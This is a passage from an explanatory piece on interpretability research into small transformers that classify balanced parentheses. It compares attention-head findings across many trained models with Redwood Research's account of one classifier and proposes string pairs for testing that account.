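*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* examines this variation in a task very close to Redwood's. The researchers trained 270 transformers to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses. The models had one, two or three layers, with two or four heads per layer. The researchers also tried three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. For each of these 18 combinations, they trained 15 models with different starting weights and data orders.

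The researchers chose training strings for which two different rules gave the same answers. Half the strings were balanced, and the other half had unequal numbers of open and close parentheses, so a model could get everything right by checking the nesting or by comparing the counts. The researchers then tested each model on 1,000 strings with equal counts but bad nesting, which had not appeared in training. A model should reject these strings if it checks nesting and accept them if it only compares counts.

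All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar data, but they fell into distinct groups on the new strings. Some followed the nesting rule, some followed the counting rule, and some accepted any string that began with an open parenthesis. None of the one-layer models learned the nesting rule.

The models that relied on the first parenthesis suggest another possible origin for the redundant check in Redwood's classifier. These one-layer models, trained without weight decay, did much better than this crude rule on familiar strings but fell back on it for unfamiliar ones. Other one-layer models often behaved the same way for a while early in training. The researchers think this behaviour comes from a leftover circuit that the model learns to suppress on familiar data. Redwood's classifier could likewise have learned to check the first parenthesis early and then kept the check, but it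 has three layers, so the comparison is uncertain.

The main result is that two- and three-layer models with at least one hierarchical attention head, meaning one that tracks nesting depth, were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. To identify these heads, the researchers measured how much attention the end token gave to each parenthesis in familiar strings. They counted a head as hierarchical if a threshold on this attention perfectly separated positions with negative depth from those with non-negative depth in at least 80% of the strings that contained both.

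Some of these heads gave more attention to positions with negative depth, much as Redwood believed head 2.1 does. Among models with hierarchical heads, 9% had only this kind, 8% had it alongside another kind, and 81% had only "sign-matching" heads, which attend to negative depths when the string's final depth is negative and to non-negative depths otherwise.

To test whether the attention patterns caused the behaviour, the researchers made every head in each model attend evenly to the preceding tokens. On the new strings, models with negative-depth heads became less accurate, which suggests that negative-depth attention helps implement the nesting rule. Models with sign-matching heads became more accurate, so sign-matching attention seemed to reduce accuracy, even though its presence predicted that a model would follow the rule.

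Independently trained models sometimes develop heads like the proposed head 2.1, and the attention seems to matter. Both findings are encouraging for Redwood's account, but the sign-matching heads are a reason for caution. In a different network, someone who saw a head tracking nesting depth could easily have concluded that it carried out the horizon test, when it actually made the test less reliable.

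Redwood Research recognised a related problem with causal scrubbing. A model may use a rule of thumb that sometimes fails, along with other components that counteract the rule. On inputs where the rule works, those components only worsen the model's performance, so a hypothesis that ignores them can overstate how much of that performance the rule explains.

The intervention also affected the two kinds of data very differently. On familiar strings, making attention even reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.5%, and the size of this effect was only weakly correlated (0.24) with its size on the new strings. This may be partly because a model can classify the familiar strings by counting alone, which requires only even attention. A test on familiar data alone would have made the attention patterns look almost irrelevant.

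Redwood's explanation faces the same problem because Redwood tested it only on random strings. Most unbalanced random strings fail both main tests, so a component may be important for strings that fail only the horizon test even if a swap to it barely raises the loss on this data. Head 1.1 is an obvious candidate. Components can also change roles. A quarter of the sign-matching heads became negative-depth heads on the new strings.

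Knowing that a model has a hierarchical head helps predict which general rule it will follow, but not which particular strings it will get wrong. The approach also needs a large population of models, while Redwood was trying to explain a single model.

### A partial circuit that predicts errors

The bracket-counting model that Gao and colleagues studied comes closer to what Shlegeris had in mind. They used their description of the model's averaging circuit to predict its mistakes on long nested lists and after unmatched brackets in a comment. For the long lists, they confirmed the errors without removing the parts of the model outside the circuit, and found that the errors closely tracked the fall in the averaged signal.

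The explanation behind these predictions was far from complete. The main description covers six channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers left out another 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have 1,217 more connections. They tested their circuits with mean ablation, but said they would ultimately need some variant of causal scrubbing to be fully confident in them.

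An explanation can therefore predict errors while omitting a large part of the computation. The 72% explanation of the parenthesis classifier has known gaps, but it may still identify the strings that the classifier gets wrong. However, the bracket-counting model had the advantage of sparse weights, whereas Redwood's classifier is an ordinary dense network.

The averaging mechanism makes similar predictions for Redwood's classifier. Consider two strings of 40 parentheses built from the same pieces:

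- String A is `())(` followed by 18 copies of `()`.
- String B is 18 copies of `()` followed by `())(`.

Strings A and B both start with an open parenthesis and have equal numbers of open and close parentheses, so they pass the start-open count test. Each is unbalanced because its depth, scanned from the right, is −1 at exactly one position. In string A, this is position 4, where the open proportion is 19/37, or about 0.514. In string B, it is position 40, where the open proportion is 1.

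If Redwood's account is right, the failure in string A should be much harder for head 2.1 to detect, and the classifier should give string A a higher probability of being balanced. The adjusted open proportion leads to the same prediction unless head 0.0 gives more than about 95% of its attention at position 40 to the earlier parentheses. A researcher could run many such pairs, moving the failure one step at a time, and check whether the classifier's confidence changes as the formula predicts. Head 1.1 might interfere by detecting some of the failures, in which case the pairs that broke the pattern would help to show which failures it responds to.
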